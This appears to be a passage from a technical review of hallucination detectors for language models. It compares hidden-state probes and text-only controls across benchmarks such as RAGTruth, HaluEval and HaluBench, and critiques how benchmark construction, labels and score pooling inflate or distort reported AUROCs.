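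| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The two probes are nearly equal on Local, and the gap on Final is large only for Llama. Lu and colleagues also use eight *dynamic metrics*, which measure how the score behaves when an error begins, when the model recovers and during a false alarm. They report that the averaging baseline does much worse on these metrics than its AUROC suggests.

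The claim to identify 78% of chains correctly as the reasoning unfolds is less impressive than it sounds. That figure matches the accuracy of the Final judgment for Llama. About 73% of Llama's answers were wrong before filtering, so flagging every chain would have been nearly as accurate. One baseline, LLM-Check, was 77% accurate with an AUROC of only 0.57.

Detecting errors early was also difficult. At a threshold of 0.5, the step probes for Llama caught about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain and more than 80% in the last third. The first figure matters most to an operator who wants to stop a long calculation before it wastes time.

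The labels depend on the complete chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided whether the final answer was correct, then labelled the steps with that knowledge. Lu and colleagues discarded chains whose labels were inconsistent, for instance if a long run of errors ended in a correct answer without any valid correction. This left roughly 8,200 of about 9,900 questions. The probe uses no later text, but a live monitor would also run on the kinds of chain that the filter removed.

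### SingProbe on fixed and free text

Ant Group tested its monitor in both settings, so its results bear most directly on the dispute. Most of SingProbe's training data has only one label per response, although the probe has to score every token. If training treated every token in a hallucinated answer as an error, the probe would learn to flag the correct opening words too. Ant Group reduces this problem by weighting the tokens. Token t, with a current score of pₜ, has a weight proportional to

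exp(β × pₜ / T),

where T is a fixed setting. The factor β is near 0 when the scores are all similar, which makes the weights equal, and rises to at most 1 as they spread out. For three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, β = 1 and T = 0.5 would give weights of 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. In a hallucinated answer, the training then concentrates on the suspicious token. In a correct answer, it concentrates on the worst false alarm.

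Ant Group states that its main detection tests replay fixed responses, whereas a deployed monitor must judge text as the model produces it. In the online test, Ling-3.0-tiny and Ling-3.0-flash wrote their own answers to questions from seven datasets, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B labeled the answers. The test compared SingProbe with three other hidden-state methods: DRIFT, HaMI, and SAPLMA in two input formats. The table shows each method's average AUROC in this test and on the six offline benchmarks.

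| Detector | Tiny, offline | Tiny, online | Flash, offline | Flash, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DRIFT | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SAPLMA (response format) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| HaMI | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA (raw format) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Every detector scored lower online, by 0.07 to 0.15. The two tests have no dataset in common, so free generation may not be the cause. The offline sets include dialogue and text based on supplied documents, while the online sets include mathematics and trivia. Ant Group would have needed another model's answers to the same online questions to isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

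With flash, the detectors rank in the same order offline and online, and with tiny only the bottom two swap places. But SingProbe's lead over DRIFT with flash grew from 0.001 offline to 0.07 online, so someone choosing between them from the offline average would have seen almost no difference.

That lead depends heavily on the choice of datasets. With tiny, SingProbe came first on three of the seven: the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH-500, and the trivia set NQ-Open. On MATH-500 it scored 0.73 against DRIFT's 0.44. Without the two mathematics sets, DRIFT's average would be slightly higher than SingProbe's, at 0.67 against 0.66. With flash, SingProbe led on five datasets but scored 0.49, about chance, on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

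Ant Group, which made SingProbe, ran this test itself. For the safety comparisons, it trained three rival probes on the same data as SingProbe, but it doesn't mention doing so when describing the hallucination baselines. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in training data.

The online safety test, which looked for harmful content, has weaker labels. It scored each of four detectors against the majority vote of the other three, so the labels differed between detectors. If only one detector recognised a harmful answer, the test would count that detector as wrong. With flash, SingProbe had the highest average F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, at 0.65. With tiny, it had the lowest, at 0.47. These figures measure agreement among the detectors and don't reflect errors that the detectors share.

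### Different text, new labels and repeatability

Comparisons are harder to control when models generate freely, because two models given the same prompts write different answers with different numbers of errors. Obeso and colleagues used the same 2,000 long-form test prompts for all their models, but each probe was still tested on its own model's answers. A probe may score higher only because its model's mistakes are more obvious. Every new set of answers also needs labels, and a second team that repeats the run may get different text.

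The first problem affects comparisons between models much more than comparisons between detectors, because several passive detectors can score the same run. In Ant Group's online hallucination test, each Ling model wrote one set of answers and all five methods scored it, so the detectors had the same text and labels, as they would offline. The problem does affect detector comparisons if a detector changes what the model writes, as an active LoRA probe does.

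Supporters of live testing can also reply that operators need to know about this variety. Someone who deploys Ling-3.0-flash has to catch that model's errors, and older mistakes by other models may be easier or harder to catch. New answers also help when a detector has trained on public data. SingProbe's training material includes the training portions of public hallucination datasets. Its offline test questions may resemble that material in style and in the way errors arise, whereas the answers that Ling generated for the online test were new.

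The cost of labels is a harder objection to answer. Obeso and colleagues paid for web searches and still report that label errors limit how well a probe can train and how far anyone can trust its score. A cheaper judge with reference answers works for trivia and mathematics, but few questions people ask a chat model have reference answers.

Repeatability depends mostly on what the researchers save. If they publish the prompts, token numbers, labels and recorded states, as HELM largely does, others can test new passive detectors on the same run. The live test then becomes a stored on-policy benchmark. It stays on-policy only while the model remains in use, because after an update the saved answers come from a different model.

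Some interventions can be studied in the same way. Ant Group tested whether SingProbe's safety score could steer a model away from harmful answers. It sampled 24 short continuations from each of 16 partly written answers, then completed each continuation eight times. Discarding the half with the highest scores reduced the share of harmful completions from about 76% to 53%. Ant Group applied this cut-off after the model had written all 3,072 completions. Others could therefore test a different detector on the same completions, as long as it only chooses among continuations that the model has already written.

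## The case that benchmark construction explains many high scores

A language model computes its hidden states from text, so they carry information about the text's length, topic and format, whether or not they also carry information about its truth. If the hallucinated responses in a benchmark tend to be longer, or to come from one kind of task, a probe can score well by detecting length or task instead of hallucination. Critics argue that many published scores arise this way.

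Even in online tests, a probe can score well by detecting the type of request rather than the hallucination. If a model makes most of its errors when it turns tables into prose, a probe that detects such requests will score well on freshly written answers too.

The usual check is a text-only control, a baseline that uses the words but not the hidden states. If the control has an AUROC of 0.80 and a probe has 0.82, there is little reason to think the hidden states add anything. The result doesn't prove that they add nothing, since two detectors can reach the same AUROC using different information.

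### Benchmarks that supply the answers

HaluEval, a common question-answering benchmark, pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT wrote. Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify it as an answer-in-prompt benchmark, along with MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. The other two sets in their study, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain free responses, although six older models, not the models under test, wrote the ones in RAGTruth.

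They ran 22 detection methods on all six sets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on two of the sets with eleven other models. Their text-only control, TxTemb, measures how similar two answers are in wording. It assigns a weight to each word in an answer, with higher weights for words that are rare elsewhere, and computes the cosine similarity of the two answers' weights, which is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. TxTemb's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

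The paper also introduces a static probe called DRIFT, which uses the change in the hidden states between layers:

1. The model processes the prompt and the response, and the software saves the hidden states at four depths, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way up the stack.
2. At each depth, the software averages the states over the response's tokens.
3. For each of the six pairs of depths, it subtracts one average from the other. It also records the length of this difference and the cosine similarity of the two averages.
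4. A linear probe, trained on labelled responses, turns all these numbers into one score. Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states have 8,192 numbers each, so the probe has 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 inputs.

DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own responses to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT scored 0.62. They attribute most of the original score to the benchmark's format. But the new responses also needed new labels, and the paper doesn't explain where these came from. The errors also differ, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than falsehoods ChatGPT was asked to write, even if the wording doesn't reveal either kind.

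The results also don't show that this format explains the published scores of earlier detectors. Six of the 22 methods scored 0.85 or more on HaluEval, and five of those are Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own. The sixth is HaMI, at 0.86. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 and MIND 0.48, so the format didn't help them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their own reimplementation of MIND, which learns from labels based on token entropy instead of Wikipedia continuations. Li and colleagues got much higher scores for MIND in OpenHalDet.

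On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. Their lowest scores, 0.77 and 0.79, were with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. SelfCheckGPT, which needs ten extra responses per question, averaged 0.56.

### Numbers that don't agree

Several of the paper's figures conflict with one another.

| Result | One figure | Another figure |
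|---|---|---|
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 (text) | 0.39 to 0.78 (main results) |
| TxTemb on HaluBench | about 0.50 (diagram) | 0.77 (main results) |
| MIND on HaluBench | at most 0.62 (text) | 0.67 (main results) |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 (main results) | 0.91 and 0.64 (later tables) |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 (main results) | 0.89 and 0.40 (later tables) |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 (main results) | 0.80 (table of transfer tests) |

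The RAGTruth conflict affects one of the paper's main claims, that no method significantly beats chance on that set. The 0.78 belongs to a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled responses, and the appendix repeats the figure. The RAGTruth sample has 500 responses, split 153 to 347 between the two labels. Random guessing would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56 on a sample of this size, or between 0.38 and 0.62 on the fifth held out for testing. Chance therefore doesn't explain the 0.78, so either the figure is a mistake or RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark the paper describes.

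TxTemb, a control, scores 0.77 on HaluBench, which means the free responses contain wording cues, although the paper assumes they don't. DRIFT and SAPLMA still score 0.14 higher than TxTemb.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also apply their rule unevenly. It flags any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the TxTemb control's. DRIFT's 0.73 on TruthfulQA is only 0.04 above the control, but the paper counts it as a verified internal signal. Averaged over the twelve models, DRIFT scores 0.67 on TruthfulQA, which is below the control, and SAPLMA's 0.71 is too close to the control to pass. On HaluEval, DRIFT is 0.02 below the control, but the paper lists its 0.96 in the main results as the best score free of artifacts.

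TxTemb itself is a larger problem. The published formula is

score = cosine(words of the hallucinated answer, words of the reference answer).

This calculation gives one score per pair of answers, not one per response. If a set contains both answers from every pair, the hallucinated and correct answers have the same scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. The 0.98 must come from another calculation. Perhaps the software compares each response with the reference answer. A correct response would then match itself, and a score near 1 would come from using the answer key. A detector that is given only a single response can't make that comparison, so 0.98 doesn't measure how much the wording of a response reveals about its label.

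A separate study of how researchers label responses, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than the correct ones, so an answer's length gives some indication of whether it is hallucinated.

The claim that TxTemb explains 81% of the variance in detector scores on the four answer-in-prompt sets is also doubtful. TxTemb has one value per set, so it can explain only differences between sets, but scores within HaluEval alone range from 0.43 to 1.00. Across all 22 methods in the main results, differences between sets account for only about 5% of the variance.

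The HaluBench result for trained probes is the paper's best-supported finding, because it holds across twelve models. The fall in DRIFT's score on HaluEval is good reason to distrust high scores on that benchmark, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The broader conclusion, that benchmark artifacts explain much of the field's progress, needs evidence from other researchers' published detectors.

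### A rule that looks only at the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some of that evidence by examining ReDeEP, the detector with the best published results on RAGTruth. ReDeEP compares how much a model attends to the supplied document with how much its layers add from knowledge stored in training. It treats heavy use of stored knowledge as a sign of hallucination.

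RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). Data-to-text produces far more hallucinations than the other two. Dubanowska and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat imply that 123 of its 150 data-to-text responses in the test set were hallucinated, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries.

They therefore tried a rule that marks every data-to-text response as hallucinated and every other response as correct. Its AUROC follows from counting pairs, as in the earlier example. The 226 hallucinated responses and 224 correct ones make 50,624 pairs. In 48% of these, the hallucinated response is data-to-text and the correct one is not, so the rule orders them correctly. In 5%, only the correct response is data-to-text, so the rule orders them wrongly. The remaining 47% are ties, which count half. The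 AUROC is therefore 0.48 + 0.47/2, or about 0.71.

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

ReDeEP scores higher overall than on any single task, and on data-to-text it ranks responses worse than chance. Most of its apparent success comes from comparing responses from different tasks. The same is true of SAPLMA, whose overall score in the ReDeEP paper was 0.70, just below the task rule's score.

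A probe can easily use the task to predict errors. The data-to-text prompts contain data in JSON, a format with braces and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that identified these prompts from the last token's hidden state with an AUROC of 1.0. Data-to-text also had the highest error rate for every other model they list, including GPT-4, whose rates were 28% for data-to-text, 4% for questions and 8% for summaries. They don't attribute this weakness to RAGTruth, since the paper that introduced it reports results for each task. A live test would have the same weakness if someone pooled the three tasks.

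### Probes outside their training data

If a probe depends on features of one dataset, it should fail on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, ReDeEP scored 0.52, the linear probe 0.51 and SAPLMA 0.55. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings need tuning. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with Llama-3-8B when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth.

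Detectors were also trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another. SAPLMA's AUROC then averaged 0.55, with a range of 0.46 to 0.65. But it averaged only 0.56 when the training and test tasks were the same, which is already close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so changing the task could not lower it much.

Some of the other transfer scores may be too low. One detector uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features that are mostly zero. In all six cross-task tests, it flagged every response or all but one, and its AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51. These are the values that would result if the AUROC had been computed from yes-or-no outputs instead of scores. On a new task, a detector's scores can all move above the threshold while their order stays informative. AUROC is meant to measure that order, but yes-or-no outputs discard it. The linear probe's figures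 seem to have the same problem. SAPLMA's don't, because its AUROC was 0.59 in a test where it flagged everything.

An operator can choose a new threshold, as Azaria and Mitchell did for SAPLMA, but that won't fix a detector that ranks examples poorly.

DRIFT's transfer tests show that the order can change. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six sets and tested it on all of them. Trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, it scored 0.31, well below chance. A cue such as length could produce this if hallucinated responses were longer in one set and shorter in the other, though they didn't test that explanation. Trained on HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench. They present this as transfer between sets of the same type, but of the two, they classify only HaluEval as answer-in-prompt. The probe evidently learned something from HaluEval that also applies to free responses.

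### What the question alone predicts

Some detectors estimate whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of their success comes from the question. They describe three ways this can happen:

- A model may know more about some subjects than others, so the subject predicts the error rate.
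- Some questions are easier to guess. On the question set Mintaka, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that asked for a number.
- The reference answers may be incomplete. One dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". He also worked in mathematics, but a model that says so gets the label "hallucinated". A probe can then learn that questions about people's fields of work usually end in an error.

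To measure the total effect, Seo and colleagues used a small sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. The encoder turns a question into a vector, and a classifier learns to predict from this vector whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. The classifier has no access to Llama's hidden states, and the encoder is probably too small to store many of the facts needed to answer the questions. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

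They then removed some of the shortcuts by either leaving out easily guessed questions or training and testing on different subjects. The probe in this table uses Llama's hidden state at the point where the answer begins.

| Dataset | Question only | Probe | Question only, after the change | Probe, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (new subjects) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA (no two-choice questions) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
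| Mintaka (both changes) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (new subjects) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe's score fell on every dataset, by as much as 0.18, but stayed above the control. On the three datasets with short answers, its lead over the control grew or stayed about the same. On Explain, which has long answers, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

Seo and colleagues treat the lead over the control as the share of the score that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This assumes that the contributions from the question and from that awareness add up, but AUROCs generally aren't additive. A control at 0.83 limits the lead to at most 0.17, so a small lead on ParaRel may partly reflect this limit. The encoder may also miss features of the question that a larger model would represent, such as how obscure a person is. The lead would then include information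 that is in the question.

A detector that uses the finished answer has more information, but it can also use the same shortcuts. If the subject alone gives an AUROC of 0.83, a probe on the answer can reach that score from the subject before using any other information.

### Labels that depend on length

The way researchers label responses can also create a shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* examines ROUGE-L, a measure from summarisation research that many detector studies have used to decide whether an answer is correct. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference answer. With P as the sequence's share of the response and R as its share of the reference,

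ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R).

A common rule labels a response as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "1889" and the model writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". The shared sequence is one word long, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.29. The answer is right, but the rule labels it a hallucination. A correct response of n words scores 2/(n + 1) against a one-word reference, which is below 0.3 when n is at least 6. A detector that measures only length would agree with these labels much of the time.

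Three people checked 200 answers that Mistral-7B wrote to real search queries. Of the answers that the ROUGE rule marked as errors, 40% really were errors. Of those that GPT-4o-mini marked as errors when given the reference answers, 74% were. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary answers.

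The study then scored the same detectors against both kinds of label. These are average AUROCs over three question-answering sets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
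| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

With Mistral, every detector scored lower against the judge's labels than against ROUGE labels, and EigenScore went from first place to second. With Llama, three of the four scored slightly higher. The effect of ROUGE labels therefore depends on the model, and they don't always raise scores. The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop, is for perplexity on one dataset with Mistral, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop from the original score, and the 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower score instead.

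Even under the judge's better labels, wrong answers still tended to be longer than right ones. When the prompt included five example answers, using the average length of ten sampled answers as a detector scored 0.72 with Llama and 0.71 with Mistral, while EigenScore scored 0.75 and 0.69. EigenScore's values also correlate strongly with length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may be little more than a measure of length that takes more computation.

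Whether answer length counts as an artefact depends on what the score is for. If a model really does ramble when it is wrong, an operator can use length as a signal without needing hidden states. But a new instruction about answer length could remove that signal.

The study covers only detectors that don't train on labelled answers. A probe trained on ROUGE labels could learn the labelling rule's mistakes, just as one trained on the judge's labels in OpenHalDet could learn the judge's mistakes.

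### How much the controls leave unexplained

Defenders of hidden-state detectors can reply that trained probes often beat the controls. DRIFT and SAPLMA beat TxTemb on HaluBench by 0.14. The linear probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 within each RAGTruth task, where a rule based only on the task scores 0.50. The probe in Seo and colleagues' experiments kept a lead after they removed the most obvious shortcuts.

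Two further results support this reply. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu restricted DRIFT to a single layer, its score on HaluBench rose from 0.74 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.90 at 85%. Simple cues such as length should be available in the early layers too, so the probe seems to need something that the model computes later. Seo and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the probabilities of the most likely first tokens when the model must answer in one word. Those few probabilities can't contain much information about a question's subject or type, but with new subjects the method still scored 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka, slightly above the hidden-state probe on both. This suggests that the model's uncertainty contains information about its errors, at least for short factual answers.

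The size of a probe's lead is harder to interpret because it depends on how good the control is. DRIFT was trained on labelled HaluBench responses, while TxTemb uses a formula with no trainable parameters. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have closed part of the 0.14 gap. The controls also use very little information. TxTemb compares words, the sentence encoder takes only the question as input, and the other baselines use only the task or the length. None of them checks whether the answer makes sense, as a second language model could.

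## What changes when a generation monitor is adapted to an offline benchmark

Researchers have to reduce a generation monitor's token scores to a single number to include it in a benchmark with one label per response. They often also change the text it scores, the hidden states it uses or the labels it is trained on. Some of these changes raise the monitor's benchmark performance and others lower it, so two studies can report very different results for detectors with the same name.

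### Detector, benchmark and alignment

Belikova and Rykov write the dependence of a score on its benchmark as a formula. Each example in a benchmark B has an input x, a response y, some evidence E for checking the response, and a label ℓ. The benchmark also has a metric μ, which compares a prediction with the label. The reported score of a detector d is then

S(d; B) = average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the examples in B, where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

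The *alignment* Π converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark needs. It can be a threshold, an aggregation rule or both. In the Eiffel Tower example, d returns nine numbers, and Π might keep the largest or take the mean.

A researcher can combine a monitor's token scores into a response score, but can't work out from a response score which token was wrong. A response-level benchmark can therefore include a monitor, but it doesn't measure whether the monitor locates the error.

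The formula needs a small change for AUROC, which compares responses in pairs. Each pair has one hallucinated and one correct response, and the score is the share of pairs in which Π(d) is higher for the hallucinated one. The formula also treats the detector d as fixed, but researchers often retrain it on the benchmark's own examples, which changes d as well as Π.

### Whose text the monitor scores

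A benchmark may contain another model's text, or errors that someone created on purpose. Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks into three classes by where the errors come from:

- *Natural* benchmarks collect ordinary model outputs, and annotators look for errors afterwards.
- *Semi-natural* benchmarks contain errors that models made themselves, but under conditions chosen to cause them. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the passage a model needs to answer the question.
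- *Synthetic* benchmarks contain errors made to order. HaluEval's false answers belong here.

RAGTruth has been classed as natural because nobody inserted its errors. That label doesn't indicate whether a detector reads the hidden states of the same model that wrote the responses. RAGTruth's responses by Llama-2-7B-Chat are on-policy for a probe on that model. Every response in the dataset is off-policy for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released after the dataset was complete.

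The origin of HaluBench is less clear. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as free responses that an automated judge labelled, but they also report a HaluBench score for TxTemb, their word-similarity control, which compares the hallucinated answer with a reference answer. They list TxTemb as not applicable to RAGTruth. HaluBench therefore seems to come with reference answers, and some of its false answers may be altered versions of these. If so, the AUROC of 0.91 that trained probes reached on HaluBench is weaker evidence that they can detect the errors models make unprompted. The paper is also inconsistent about TruthfulQA, which its main list places among the answer-in-prompt sets and two appendices describe as live-generation data.

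A monitor trained on its own model's output tends to score lower on off-policy text, because the states and errors differ from those in its training data. Synthetic errors can raise its score, as DRIFT's much higher score on HaluEval's ready-made answers suggests.

### Training on edited errors

Edited errors are easy to produce in large numbers, which makes them attractive for training. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe trained on edited errors can find the errors a model makes by itself. The three tasks were summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. In each task, the response had to follow the supplied source.

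The sampled errors come from responses written by Llama-2-13B. Three annotators marked the shortest spans that would have to change to make a response faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it. The share of responses with at least one hallucination was 28% for summaries, 54% for restaurant descriptions and 70% for conversational replies. These rates are partly the result of the researchers choosing the number of example answers in the prompt to balance faithful and hallucinated responses, so the data partly resembles the semi-natural class.

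The edited errors in summaries came from an existing collection in which people had altered reference summaries. For the other two tasks, the source was edited and the response left alone. One restaurant description reads, "Close to The Sorrento you can find Clowns pub." If Clowns is no longer listed as a pub in the attributes, the sentence becomes unsupported, although its wording hasn't changed. A text-only control that sees just the response couldn't detect that edit.

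The probes worked well when the training and test data came from the same task and contained the same kind of error. On whole responses, they scored higher than an expert annotator. They transferred poorly from one task to another and from edited errors to sampled ones. The poor transfer from edited to sampled errors could have come from training on artificial errors or from training on off-policy text, since the reference responses didn't come from Llama.

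Later experiments used probes trained off-policy on freely written text, without edited errors. This training did little harm to Obeso and colleagues' probes but harmed MIND much more.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu make the stronger claim that a probe trained on answer-in-prompt data inverts its signal in live use. Their transfer tests only partly support this. On HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.33 after training on MedHallu and 0.35 after training on the legal questions, so it ranked the responses the wrong way round. But it ranked them mostly the right way round after training on TruthfulQA (0.59) or HaluEval. Its lowest score came after training on RAGTruth, where the errors are natural.

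### Which states the detector receives

Belikova and Rykov advise researchers to report the result as a different signal when the model that reads a stored response is not the one that generated it. Using a different model penalises a monitor that relies on the generator's own uncertainty. It could favour a monitor that relies on knowledge, if the reading model has more knowledge than the generator.

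What researchers store also limits what they can test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that all their internal-state methods can share one cache, which they describe as holding one vector per layer for each response. A monitor can't score individual tokens from such a cache. OpenHalDet's software can save states for every token, but Li and colleagues write that its default profiling configuration keeps only a fixed number of tokens from the end of the response. The state at an early mistake in a long answer would then be missing.

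Pooling, or averaging the states, can greatly change a detector's score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested two similar linear classifiers on HaluEval. Their version of SAPLMA, which reads the last token's state in one layer, scored 0.54. A variant of DRIFT, which averages the states over the response in each of three layers and joins the averages, scored 0.95. The extra layers probably explain little of this gap, since in a separate test of DRIFT on HaluBench, using four layers instead of the best single one added only 0.017. The average may contain cues from across the answer that are weak in the last state. The two classifiers scored almost the same on HaluBench and RAGTruth.

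Because an average over the finished response uses look-ahead, it favours the detector compared with live use. Pooling doesn't have to work this way. One of the probes that CH-Wang and colleagues designed takes a weighted average of only the states up to the current token. At token i, the weight of an earlier token j is

exp(q · hⱼ) / (exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hᵢ)),

where hⱼ is the state at token j and q is a vector learned in training. The weights add up to 1, and the probe can compute them as the response appears.

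### From six token scores to one

Suppose a monitor scores two responses of six tokens each. Response A contains one false date and is otherwise plain. Response B is correct but full of rare names, which slightly raise the monitor's hallucination scores throughout.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hallucinated) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
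| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The maximum ranks A above B, but the mean reverses the order. On a benchmark of only these two responses, the same monitor would have an AUROC of 1 with one rule and 0 with the other. Averaging only the highest scores doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the ranking depends on how many scores are averaged. The mean of the top two puts A ahead, 0.48 to 0.40, while the mean of the top three puts B ahead, 0.38 to 0.35.

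Taking the maximum of a monitor's scores over a response works better than taking the mean when errors are short and local. This is especially true of monitors whose training rewards a single high score within an error, as in the work of Obeso and colleagues. If an error runs through the whole response, many moderate scores may be better evidence than one high score, and the mean can do better. The maximum also tends to rise with length, because a longer response gives more chances for a high score. If a benchmark's hallucinated responses are longer, this helps the monitor for a reason unrelated to the errors. A researcher who tries several ways of combining scores and reports the one that does best on the test set also gives the monitor an advantage it wouldn't have in use.

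Pooling the states is closely related to taking the mean of the scores. For a linear probe with weights w, bias b and T tokens,

w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = average of (w · hₜ + b) over all tokens.

Before the sigmoid function converts outputs to scores between 0 and 1, the probe's output for the averaged state is therefore the average of its token outputs. In the example, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.35, so the false date counts for even less than it does in the ordinary mean. These scores assume that the probe keeps its weights. Researchers who pool states normally train a new probe on the pooled vectors, which may recover some of what averaging loses.

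### Training labels and thresholds

Retraining a monitor on the benchmark's labels usually gives it an advantage, because it can learn patterns in how the judge labels. Li and colleagues retrained MIND this way because they considered its Wikipedia labels too closely tied to the labels' original setting. Their overview of methods still lists MIND as unsupervised.

They treated SEP, the semantic entropy probe, in much the same way. SEP normally learns to predict, from a model's hidden states, how much the model's answers would differ in meaning if resampled. The overview describes that training, but the appendix describes a classifier trained on responses labeled correct or hallucinated.

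The version of MIND that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested learns from *pseudo-labels*, which software assigns without checking the facts, in this case by applying a threshold to entropy. A network trained this way learns to recognise uncertainty, so it will do poorly if uncertainty doesn't separate correct from hallucinated responses. Elsewhere they call MIND a variance detector, which doesn't match the original MIND either. They also mention re-running MIND and other baselines with "corrected official code", but their methods section says that MIND was a reimplementation, so it is unclear which version produced the published scores.

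Scoring by AUROC favours a monitor because it requires no threshold, whereas a monitor in use needs one to raise an alarm. Accuracy and F1 do require a threshold, and can favour or penalise the monitor depending on how it is set. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 catches the false date when responses are scored by their maximum, but flags neither response when they are scored by their mean. Keeping the old threshold after changing the scoring rule therefore penalises the monitor, while setting a new one with labelled examples from the benchmark favours it, because an operator may not have such examples.

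### MIND and SAPLMA on RAGTruth

The two studies' results differ most clearly on RAGTruth. The first four columns of scores come from Li and colleagues, and the last comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
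| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

In one study the detectors work moderately well, and in the other they are close to chance. The conditions differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | The model under test | Older models |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini | Human annotators |
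| Share used for training | 60% | 80% of 500 responses |
| MIND's training labels | The benchmark's labels | Entropy-based pseudo-labels |
| SAPLMA's classifier | Neural network | Logistic regression |
| AUROC below 0.5 | Reversed | Reported unchanged |

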